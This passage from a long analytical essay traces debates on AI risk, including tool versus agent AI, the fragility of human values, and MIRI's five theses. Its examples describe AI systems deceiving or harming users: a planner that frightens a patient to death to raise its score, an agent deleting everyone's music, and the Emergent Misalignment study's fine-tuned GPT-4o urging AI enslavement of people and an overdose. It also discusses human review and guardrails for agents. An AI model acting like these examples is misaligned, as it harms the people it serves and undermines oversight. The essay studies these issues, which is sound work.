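Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about whether a tool would improve itself. Tallinn argued that asking the program for better versions of its own code would be the easiest way to make it more powerful. Karnofsky expected people to work out how the human brain makes predictions and run the same method on faster hardware. That method had been tested over millions of years of evolution, he said, so even a very intelligent program might need long experiments to improve on it. He also thought that if the program could already design superweapons or cure diseases, its owner would probably ask it to do that first.

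Karnofsky called a tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he expected that the first reckless person to switch one on would take over the world. He claimed only that the danger would come from the user, not the machine, and that research on Friendly AI would do little about it. Tallinn agreed that such research would not help much once such a tool existed, although it might help someone build a Friendly AI first.

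By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky were mostly arguing about probabilities. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10% because the prediction contained too many "ands", and probably below 1% once he considered other evidence. A year later, Karnofsky made the same complaint about the Institute's scenario in his third objection.

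### A plan that nobody can check

Yudkowsky wrote the Institute's reply in June 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman. In an earlier essay, "Dreams of Friendliness", he had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to pick out a few useful thoughts from a vast number of useless ones. Karnofsky had quoted this as the nearest thing to an answer he had found, but objected that it was vague and did not explain why existing software works without such goals.

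The 2012 reply puts more weight on engineering. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no program could check every possible action, so step 2 of the sketch can't work as written. A real planner has to search selectively and settle for a good answer. Yudkowsky compared this to Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but by his account mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to find a method that solves every position in at most twenty moves, and they succeeded by inventing new algorithms. A machine that plans better than people would have to do that sort of research itself. The sketch hides this need for invention, and the resulting plan depends on what the machine can easily invent as well as on what the user asked for.

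This makes step 7 difficult too. Suppose the machine prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not even confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the answer, and the difference between a tool and an agent would shrink because they would only be carrying out the machine's instructions.

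The protein example is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells without understanding why it works. Testing helps much less with a plan that people can try only once, such as a reform of the world's banks, or one whose harm appears twenty years later.

Yudkowsky argued that an obvious remedy, scoring plans partly on how well the user understands them, creates a new problem because the machine then chooses its explanations for their effect on a person. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of her disease. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan's score is the percentage chance that the disease goes away, minus one point for every $1,000 spent.

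| What the machine could offer | Chance that the disease goes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90% | $20,000 | 70 |
| Tablets | 60% | $5,000 | 55 |
| A report that she will certainly die soon | 100% | $0 | 100 |

The third option scores highest because the machine predicts that the patient will believe the report and end her life. Her death would end the disease, and she would have spent nothing. The report might even be accurate, since she would die soon. The score doesn't count her survival, which neither she nor the programmer thought to mention.

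Changing what the machine is rewarded for doesn't necessarily help. If it scores advice only by how good the outcome is, a false statement may be the best way to get the user to bring that outcome about. If it scores advice by how happy the user is, the best advice may be to take drugs.

Karnofsky's sketch avoids this particular mistake. It scores actions that the user might take, and a fixed procedure then prints the one that scores highest. If that action were frightening the patient to death, the display would list her death among the consequences and she would refuse. *Tools versus agents*, another *Less Wrong* post on the critique, gives a similar case. An AI asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and keep people young for ever. Anyone who sees both plans can choose the second.

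Yudkowsky's later example of a music collection is harder for Karnofsky to answer. A user asks for more space on the world's computers, and the program's plan would overwrite everybody's music. Any action has far too many consequences to list, so the program has to select which ones to display. If it has no information that people care about music, it may leave out the loss, and the user approves a plan she would have hated. This can happen without any deception, because the program lacks the knowledge of human wants that the Institute said was so hard to put into an agent.

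For this reason Yudkowsky thought a safe tool would not be much easier to design than a safe agent. Both need a model of the world and ways to find the user within that model, work out what she wants and search for plans. Designers of a tool that never rewrites itself would not have to keep its goals stable through self-modification, but he considered that only one part of the work. He wrote that telling the machine just to make suggestions was "just more English", an instruction that nobody had yet turned into mathematics.

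Yudkowsky shows convincingly that being a tool does not in itself make an AI safe. But Karnofsky had claimed that a tool would be much safer than an agent built with the same knowledge, and Yudkowsky never compares the two. Someone who forgets to mention the music might notice the omission before she approves a tool's plan, whereas an agent with the same gap in its knowledge would already have deleted the files.

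### Karnofsky's rejoinder

Karnofsky answered in the comments and asked for more precision. He proposed treating AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, as a tool. Programmers would compute its best plan, print it in readable form and ask questions about its effects. If the plan looked destructive, they would adjust the program and try again, and if it looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. After enough good plans, they might automate more of the process. He thought this would be better than working out a theory of Friendliness first, because people would learn from experiments.

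Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the request. Its equation scores the signals that reach its sensors, not the world outside, and its internal models might describe that world in terms nobody could recognise. He gave the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which patterns called gliders travel across the board. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a machine that would reliably aim to make gliders rather than to receive signals that gliders were there. He also doubted that any program could explain an alien plan without reasoning about how people would interpret its words.

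Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but said that ordinary programmers had repeatedly solved them. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't think as a person does but still makes its reasoning clear with a route map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out, but neither man had checked.

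Both men conceded some points. Karnofsky found it plausible that general AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software, but he still couldn't see why that favoured proofs of safety over tools. Yudkowsky wrote that a superhuman oracle that doesn't improve itself was unlikely but not impossible. He thought AIXI was a poor basis for describing one, but said he didn't know how to describe one formally either.

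Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. The whole case for tools depends on that gain, so this was a large gap. The mayor gains a great deal by approving or refusing a plan for her roads, but a patient gains very little by approving a DNA sequence that she can't read. Most real advice probably falls in between, and neither man offered a way to tell how much protection the approval gives.

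### Whether the main texts answer him

As Karnofsky complained, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" largely assumes that AI will be an agent. It cites a paper on the dangers of an AI that only answers questions, but he objected that this paper also describes an agent in a box. He also complained that Omohundro's 2008 paper assumes an agent, since its definition of AI includes having goals and acting on the world to achieve them. One can use that definition to show what agents will do, but not to show that advanced AI will consist of agents.

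The two texts of 2013 came out after the debate and could have filled the gap. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" examines whether better thinking leads to still better thinking, a question that also applies to tools. A laboratory could ask a tool for improvements to the tool's own code, install them by hand and ask the improved version for more. Karnofsky himself had suggested a process that does this a set number of times and then stops. So Yudkowsky's argument about speed could succeed even if every AI were a tool, but it would not show that the resulting AI had goals.

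"Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications" depends much more on AI being an agent. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent agent can have, and instrumental convergence concerns what an agent with almost any goal will try to get. Neither covers a program that ranks options and stops. Yudkowsky had written thousands of words about this objection the year before, but his short list of the Institute's claims doesn't include a thesis that advanced AI will be an agent. Readers have to look for that step in the reply of June 2012 or the emails with Tallinn.

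### From tools to agents

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risk, though not because anyone had won this debate. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled having guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and that the distinction between tools and agents was a good candidate for one of them. He gave up the guess after getting to know the field better, seeing how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He no longer assumed that experts were relying on the distinction, but this did not amount to withdrawing it.

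Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, an AI company that builds agents; LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky* dates the move to January 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined the 2011 phone call with Tallinn and doubted that terms like "friendly AI" would apply to what actually happened. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic was managing to compete while prioritizing safety.

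Gwern, the commenter who had recommended backhoes to Muehlhauser, later made the best-known case that agents would replace tthe AIs that only give advice. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion from 2023, quotes his claim that AIs which only support people will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than AIs which act for themselves. Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2012 that trading programs place orders within microseconds, that cars adjust their fuel mixture without input from the driver, and that most software runs without human advice because it costs too much or adds too little. A firm whose trading program waits for a person to approve each order will lose to a firm whose program does not. Gwern also argued that an agent can learn from the results of its actions, while a tool has to wait for someone to bring it the results.

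The language models of the early 2020s at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view. ChatGPT, released in 2022, answered questions on nearly any subject and left the user to decide whether to act on the answers. One participant in the 2023 discussion credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

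Turning a language model into an agent took very little work. Karnofsky had assumed that programmers would write one step to weigh actions and another to carry them out, and could leave out the second. Developers instead trained language models on enormous amounts of text, and the models output more text. If a model writes a command to delete some old files, a person can read it as advice, or another program can pass it to a computer that runs it and deletes the files. In 2023 hobbyists built programs such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompted a language model for the next action and then carried it out. These programs worked like Tallinn's master program, but with more harmless goals.

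The AI companies soon did the same on a larger scale. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner described reasoning and agents as additions to the line of technology that began with the early GPT models. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) had accepted by October 2025 that it was the year of agents, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought a decade of agents was more likely. Willison noticed that much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "agent". Karpathy meant something that could replace an employee or an intern, a far higher standard than a program that uses other software to finish a task.

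Only the lower standard matters for Karnofsky's objection, and by 2026 many products met it. Coding agents edit files and run programs, often for long stretches without supervision. Many ask for permission before running a risky command and let the user turn these requests off. Karnofsky had described the same route in 2012, when he suggested dropping human review of steps that had proved reliable, but he imagined careful testing each time. A programmer who has approved two hundred harmless commands in a row has strong reasons to stop reading them, even if no one has tested what the next one might do.

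Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect that people would leave general AI as a tool. Agents became ordinary products because customers wanted the work done, not just described. In 2012 he had assumed that anyone who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed. The spread of agents does not affect his claim that tools are safer, and its speed makes that claim more important.

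Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, revived the idea in February 2025. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. This design is more modest than Karnofsky's, which looks for the best plan. If a patient asked about her disease, a Scientist AI should report how likely she was to recover, given the evidence, without considering what the answer might lead her to do, so a frightening answer would have no advantage over a reassuring one.

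Bengio also responded to the spread of agents by proposing that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. The agent could then work at full speed, because a machine would do the checking that people no longer have time for. The guardrail would still need to recognise harm, including harm that is easy to overlook, such as the loss of everybody's music. The design also would not stop someone from repeatedly asking the same system which action was most likely to achieve a goal, and connecting the answers to a program that carries them out.

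## Why would an AI built by well-meaning people have harmful goals?

An AI has to take account of what people value, whether it acts or only advises. The Institute believed that even careful and kind programmers would probably fail to give a machine human values. In 2010, Goertzel tried to reconstruct the Institute's reasons for this belief.

He called its view the "Scary Idea": whoever builds an advanced AI without a proof of its safety, or something very like a proof, will probably wipe out the human race. His post, which the technology-ethics group IEET also published, gave these four premises for it:

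1. A random mind from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and may soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly AI, it will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

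Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises. But the last premise already contains most of the conclusion, and only the claims about random minds and fragile values give a sceptic a reason to believe it.

Goertzel objected least to the claim about random minds, which he called "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would keep an AI from crushing other creatures. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and take many forms today. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He was unsure what would happen if the takeoff began with an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expected researchers to find out by first building simple AIs, such as artificial toddlers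 and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities.

He agreed with the Institute more than his tone suggested. He wrote that human value is complex and also "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and that people grasp it mostly through empathy and experience rather than through rules they could write down. He concluded that an AI would learn it best by living among people, but admitted that this offered no guarantee. The Institute made much the same observation and concluded that nobody should build the AI until someone had a better method.

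### Random minds and raised minds

Goertzel stated his main objection more sharply in March 2012, in his exchange with Muehlhauser, when he recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Salamon was a guest lecturer. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a random mind would have effectively no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human way of thinking, raise it with care and make it part of society. Salamon then argued only that some risk remained and that the stakes were high. Goertzel said he had had almost the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar and several others.

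If the Institute had no better argument than this, Goertzel was right. The fact that almost no random string of letters is a recipe for bread isn't evidence about how often bakers write good recipes. The relevant question is what happens when a baker who knows roughly what she wants gets one line wrong.

Goertzel asked the Institute to retract the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied publicly that the view was common at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the argument.

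Goertzel's alternative has a weakness too, because an upbringing can only develop what is already there. A kitten raised with the same affection as a baby will not learn to keep promises. Children's brains evolved to absorb the customs of the people around them. The makers of an AI would have to build the mechanism that does this, and in 2012 nobody could say what it was. Goertzel's roughly human design might have included it by luck. But he also planned to give the AI a much stronger tendency than humans have to choose actions rationally according to its goals, which would make any mistake in those goals matter more.

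Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) debated a more radical version of the same idea in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thought that Friendliness would come mainly from "proper education, not proper design". He said that parents can't arrange to have a baby who will never become a criminal, and programmers can't do the equivalent with an AI. He believed that any intelligent system must adapt, so its original goals produce new ones as it learns. For example, a robot whose job is to keep an old man company might learn that he is easier to accompany at home, adopt the goal of keeping him there, and still pursue it after he has become lonely. Wang added that even an AI with perfect goals could do damage through ignorance in a new situation, and that people would never agree on which goals to give it.

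Muehlhauser replied that the robot could change its methods every day without changing its final goal. It has a reason to protect that goal, because it will do less to achieve it if it stops wanting it. He added that the AI would learn human values under the approach he favoured, so he wasn't sure that he and Wang disagreed about education. Wang had said that people would discover how to teach AIs by working with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser thought a good deal of work could start sooner, such as finding out what people want.

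His reply about ends works only for an AI that separates ends from means and protects the ends, and Wang didn't think an intelligent system would be like that. But Wang's view is not very reassuring, because if experience can override the goals an AI starts with, it can also override a good upbringing. One reader of the dialogue said that people are terrible at educating children, and that Wang had therefore given a reason not to build such a machine at all. Another answered that most children turn out average, not like Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

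In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book of that name alongside Yudkowsky's collected essays, and still thought both men exaggerated the danger.

### Complexity and fragility

The Institute's better argument starts from an AI whose goals are nearly right, rather than from a random mind. It rests on two claims. The first, as the *Less Wrong* wiki entry *Complexity of value* defines it, is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million sevens in a row have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million digits from rolling a die need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

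A longer page, also titled *Complexity of value*, supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. The items don't seem to reduce to one another, and each is hard to define in a way that separates the good form from the worthless one. The page concludes that nobody could write the list as one page of computer code. It also concedes that nobody can settle the matter without first deciding what makes something valuable, because a theory of ethics might show that the long list comes from a short rule.

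Fragility is the claim that losing even a small part of these values could produce a future most people would find unacceptable. The wiki entry compares this to dialing a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person 90% similar to her friend.

The comparison explains the claim well but does little to support it. A telephone number is fragile but short, so it isn't complex. A large photograph is complex but robust, since its file may hold millions of numbers and changing a thousand of them leaves the picture recognisable. Complex values could therefore be fragile like the number or robust like the photograph, and Goertzel in effect believed they were robust.

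Whether values are fragile depends partly on how they combine. Suppose an AI can divide 100 units of effort between pleasure and novelty but knows only about pleasure, so it puts all 100 units into pleasure.

| How people value the two | An even split | All on pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply pleasure by novelty | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 100 × 0 = 0 |
| They add pleasure and novelty | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

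Leaving out one of the two values destroys all the value if they multiply, but does no harm if they add. The example also shows why Goertzel's appeal to history is weaker than it looks. Past societies badly neglected some values, but none had the power to reduce a value to zero everywhere, and their members shared a human nature that kept bringing the neglected values back.

Yudkowsky's usual example was boredom. An AI that had every human value except the desire for new experiences might work out the single best experience and have everyone repeat it forever. He used the example again in his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, and presented a shorter version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, at a conference on artificial general intelligence. He observed that people who first hear of the problem tend either to propose a simple design to solve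 it or to deny that AIs need any constraint. He argued that the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended having an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them. This position was closer to Goertzel's and Wang's than either side usually admitted.

A *Less Wrong* reader objected that efficient machines would get bored anyway, because a machine that keeps trying the same thing fails to discover better ones. Another asked whether that was like saying such machines would feel hunger if they needed to eat. The objection applies only while the machine is still searching. A machine looking for the best song has good reason to try many, but once it is sure it has found the best one, it has no reason to play another, whereas people would still want variety.

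The boredom example is also limited because it assumes that programmers omit exactly one value and transfer the rest perfectly. A system that learns values from examples would more likely get many of them slightly wrong, and the telephone comparison doesn't show how bad that would be. Not every part of human nature can be essential, either. In the discussion of an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter pointed out that evolution also gave people a need for someone to fear and hate, which most of the readers there would gladly lose.

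Philosophers still disagree about how hard it is to reach a very good future. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that it is hard, but admits that this isn't intuitively obvious. If this is true, many futures that seem wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction. Few people would take that gamble, which suggests either that the essay's view overstates the difficulty or that most people have a poor sense of how much better the future could be.

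### The evidence from ethics and psychology

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), published in the same volume as "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", contains the Institute's fullest evidence on values. It begins by explaining that people expect clever machines to be good because they associate intelligence with pleasant traits such as honesty. One AI researcher had argued that machines may be more moral than people because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that a machine's ability to achieve its goals has little to do with IQ or with the human circumstances behind that statistic. They avoid the word "intelligence" and call the machine a "superoptimizer".

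Muehlhauser and Helm then ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a set of moral principles. It will enforce these throughout the universe, exactly as stated and without later correction. If the reader has no principles ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They go through several candidate principles.

| Principle | What the genie or machine might do |
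|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one perfect moment |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy people's desires | Rewire people so that all they want is to lie on the ground |
| Never harm a human | Exploit a gap in the definition of "harm", or face a situation in which every choice harms someone |

The rewiring follows from the instruction, even though it looks perverse. Each person's desires conflict with one another and with other people's, so changing the desires is easier than building a world that meets them all. Muehlhauser and Helm test only some moral theories and list about a dozen others for readers to test themselves.

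The thought experiment shows that philosophers have no short principle that anyone should give to an all-powerful, literal-minded servant. It supports the complexity thesis less directly, because people may reject each principle only because they don't yet know what they want, and a short answer may still exist. Other goals are as hard to specify as human ones. An engineer who wanted as many paperclips as possible would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip too small to hold paper does.

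Muehlhauser and Helm also consider having a machine learn ethics from examples. They retell a story about an army that trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from data) to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well at first but failed on new photographs. The army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky, who also used the story, acknowledged that it might be apocryphal, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whose proposals Yudkowsky had criticised, objected that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a system learns from rewards.

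Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from this story that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. That doesn't follow, because although the story shows that learning can fail, they have just shown that explicit principles fail too.

They also cite psychological evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In one study, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two women from photographs, then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected. Few noticed, and many explained the choice they hadn't made. One said "I like her smile", although the woman he had actually picked looked solemn. Another case involved a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. When scientists showed the word "walk" to only the right half, he got up. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

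Muehlhauser and Helm add studies in which the smell of fresh bread or a faint foul spray affected people's behaviour or moral judgement. The evidence on bad smells has since weakened. In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many experiments on disgust and found only a very small effect on moral judgement, which disappeared when they allowed for studies probably left unpublished.

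Better evidence that human values are complex comes from research on how the brain assigns value. One system repeats whatever brought a reward before, and another predicts the results of actions and plans accordingly. The brain combines their outputs and judges value against a shifting reference point, so people value an object differently once they feel they own it. This suggests that a programmer can't simply ask people what they want, or copy it from their brains without a great deal of work. But the research describes how people choose, and they may not approve of those choices on reflection.

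Muehlhauser and Helm recommend building on that last point by having an AI aim at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. For instance, if a woman craves cake but wishes she didn't, the AI would help her stop craving it. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a version for all humanity, "coherent extrapolated volition", which Goertzel called "incredibly infeasible". Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody knew whose values to include or how far those values would agree.

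Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that this reflection might make values simpler. By 2013, the Institute's complexity thesis applied even to idealised values. If they are right, their evidence about messy human brains can't establish the thesis in this stronger form.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, thought that all these stories contradicted themselves. In a favourite example, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. Loosemore replied that a machine too confused to see that its makers didn't mean this would be too confused to take over the world. He argued that to outwit every government, it would have to understand people well enough to know that they don't want the drip.

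Rob Bensinger, a *Less Wrong* writer who later worked on MIRI's communications, answered him in September 2013. He accepted that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but denied that knowing this would make it care. A tax adviser may understand exactly what the legislature meant by a law and use that understanding to find a loophole, because her job is to save her client money.

Bensinger argues that programmers set an AI's goals while it is still too weak to understand a phrase such as "make people happy". By the time it understands the phrase, it already has goals, and it will use its new understanding to pursue them. If it started out trying to raise the level of a certain brain chemical, learning what people mean by happiness gives it no reason to change its goal. The programmers can't leave the problem for the AI to solve later unless they have already given it the goal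 of solving the problem correctly.

Loosemore also objected that the AI in the drip story knows its plan came from a programming mistake and that its makers would be horrified, but carries it out anyway. He thought a machine that ignored such overwhelming evidence of an error in this case would ignore it in others, and would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Loosemore and Bensinger were describing different machines. If an AI stores its goal as a sentence and uses everything it knows to interpret it, Loosemore is right that a better understanding of people will improve its behaviour. Bensinger is right if the goal is a fixed quantity that the AI measures and tries to raise, because knowing that its makers were horrified would not change what it was trying to do. Such an AI can be very good at noticing false beliefs, since they would lower its score, but it would not count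 the goal itself as an error. Bensinger therefore showed that understanding people is not enough to make an AI safe, but he did not show that developers would build the kind of machine he feared.

### A small mistake in a Friendly AI

Karnofsky's first objection, in May 2012, was that if values are as fragile as the Institute said, its own solution looks dangerous. He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had written a Friendly utility function, believed it had an airtight argument that the function was safe, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. If the Institute then switched on a superhuman AI with that function, he put the chance of a disaster at more than 90%.

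Karnofsky saw several ways the design could go wrong. The mathematics might fail to capture what the programmers meant, or the programmers might have meant the wrong thing. Even if the goals were fine, the AI's model of the world might have a flaw that became apparent only after the AI had already changed the world a great deal. A proof would help only with the steps it covered. His underlying point was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

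Muehlhauser had conceded much of this before Karnofsky published. On 8 April he told Wang that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible" and that it looked impossible at the time. He and Helm also said it was an open question how well human values would survive an imperfect attempt to work out what people would want on reflection. The Institute answered that other teams would go on building more capable AIs whether or not anyone solved the problem, and Muehlhauser thought Friendly AI might be the only way to a good future. On this reasoning, Friendly AI is worth pursuing even if it has a 90% chance of failure, provided every alternative is more likely to fail.

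Asking an AI to work out what people would want also removes some of the danger. If its makers forget to mention music, it can discover that people care about music. But it can't correct a mistake in the procedure it uses to discover what people want, because it would check for mistakes with that same procedure. The makers therefore have fewer opportunities to make a fatal error, but they still have to get the procedure right the first time.

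The comparison answers Karnofsky only if there is no third option, and he thought people could instead build tools that they tested and corrected as they went along. His advice about testing has held up better than his prediction about tools. AI companies release a model, watch what goes wrong and adjust the next one. This protects people as long as the mistakes are visible and no single mistake is too large to recover from. The Institute denied that this would remain true of a superintelligence.

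### What language models changed

In 2012 nobody could write a program to predict that people would object to losing their music collections. By 2023 anyone could ask a language model about this and get a sensible answer. The model had learned what people value from its training text, and its developers had then trained it further by rewarding answers that people preferred. Programmers hadn't written a definition of value for it. This looked more like the education that Wang and Goertzel had recommended than the explicit goal system of Muehlhauser and Helm.

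Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should change people's minds, because OpenAI's then-leading model could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person. Developers therefore had something close to a usable measure of human value, which the Institute had thought would be very hard to write. Barnett did not claim that the Institute had expected AIs to misunderstand people, or that a model that can judge outcomes will also pursue good ones.

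People nevertheless cited Yudkowsky's old essays as evidence that he had made a false prediction. He added a preface to one of them, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying he had never claimed that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay was about how much information those values contain, which matters because people would have to get an AI to want what they value.

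Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore supports him, since it assumed that a superintelligence would understand human values. But Barnett is right about part of the older case. Muehlhauser and Helm dismissed learning from examples as unsafe, described a machine that accepts only precise specifications, and treated the difficulty of writing down values as a main obstacle. Language models have made that obstacle much smaller. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that understands human values also acts on them.

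In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues took GPT-4o, which already behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing else about ethics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It said that AIs should enslave people, and when a user complained of boredom, it sometimes suggested a large dose of sleeping pills.

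In a second version, the user said he wanted the insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's answers contained the same code, but the model did not turn hostile, so bad code alone did not cause the change. The model had apparently inferred from the first set of examples that the assistant was willing to harm the person it was helping, and had carried this over to other subjects. It needed a good grasp of human values to do that, but this did not keep it well-behaved.

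This result fits Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring, but it fits poorly with the comparison of human values to a telephone number. If each value were a separate digit, training a model to write insecure code should have damaged one digit and left the others alone. Yudkowsky himself said that he would not have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other" inside the model. A developer who strengthened one good trait might therefore strengthen the others too. But the same connection meant that training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code also made the model's answers worse on subjects unrelated to programming.

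## What do the five theses and two lemmas say, and does the conclusion follow?

Complexity and fragility are two of the five claims in the list that Yudkowsky published on the Institute's blog on 5 May 2013. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* runs to about a thousand words. Yudkowsky begins by explaining that the Institute's main worry was not that bad people would build a self-improving AI before good people did. It was that nobody, good or bad, knew how to build one with known goals that would stay the same. He then gives five claims about AI, which he calls purely factual:

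- Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently intelligent AI can make large gains from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing time on servers, and can put each gain towards the next. It will reach a very high level before it runs out of such things to do.
- Orthogonality: possible minds vary so widely that a powerful, effective agent could have almost any preferences. One such agent would always choose the action that it expected to lead to the most paperclips.
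- Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals give an agent some of the same intermediate goals. Building a galaxy full of happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does making paperclips.
- Complexity of value: even an idealised account of what people want contains a lot of information, so an AI with random goals would be very unlikely to do anything that people found worthwhile.
- Fragility of value: an AI whose goals are 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, because leaving out a single part can lose almost all of it.

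Yudkowsky thinks these claims imply two lemmas, or intermediate conclusions. The first, "indirect normativity", is that programming an AI with good-sounding goals will end badly. For example, an AI told to make people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. The makers should instead have the AI work out what people would want on reflection, as Muehlhauser and Helm had recommended. Yudkowsky adds that the makers' characters would then matter less. If two teams both did this correctly, the results should be about equally good even if one team's researchers were 20% kinder.

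The other lemma, the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", is that Friendly AI is possible but takes much more work than an AI that merely improves itself. Its makers have to get the goals right and build the rest of the machine so cleanly that the goals survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". Yudkowsky expects a very intelligent AI to take this care without prompting. But an intelligence explosion might begin in a cruder one, such as a program that makes random changes to copies of itself and keeps whichever copies perform best. That program could become more capable while its goals drifted.

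A billion is presumably a figure of speech, but it suggests how reliable each change must be. If each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of spoiling the goals, the goals would survive a billion changes only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion, which no programmer could confirm by testing. This helps explain why the Institute was so interested in mathematical proof. The calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can notice a harmful change and undo it.

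### Four theses or five

Six days earlier, the Institute had released Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on how fast an AI could improve. Yudkowsky included a shorter list of theses in it because readers who believe that a fast-growing AI is bound to kill everyone may find it hard to consider calmly whether AI will grow fast. The version revised that September has four theses, with no separate one for fragility.

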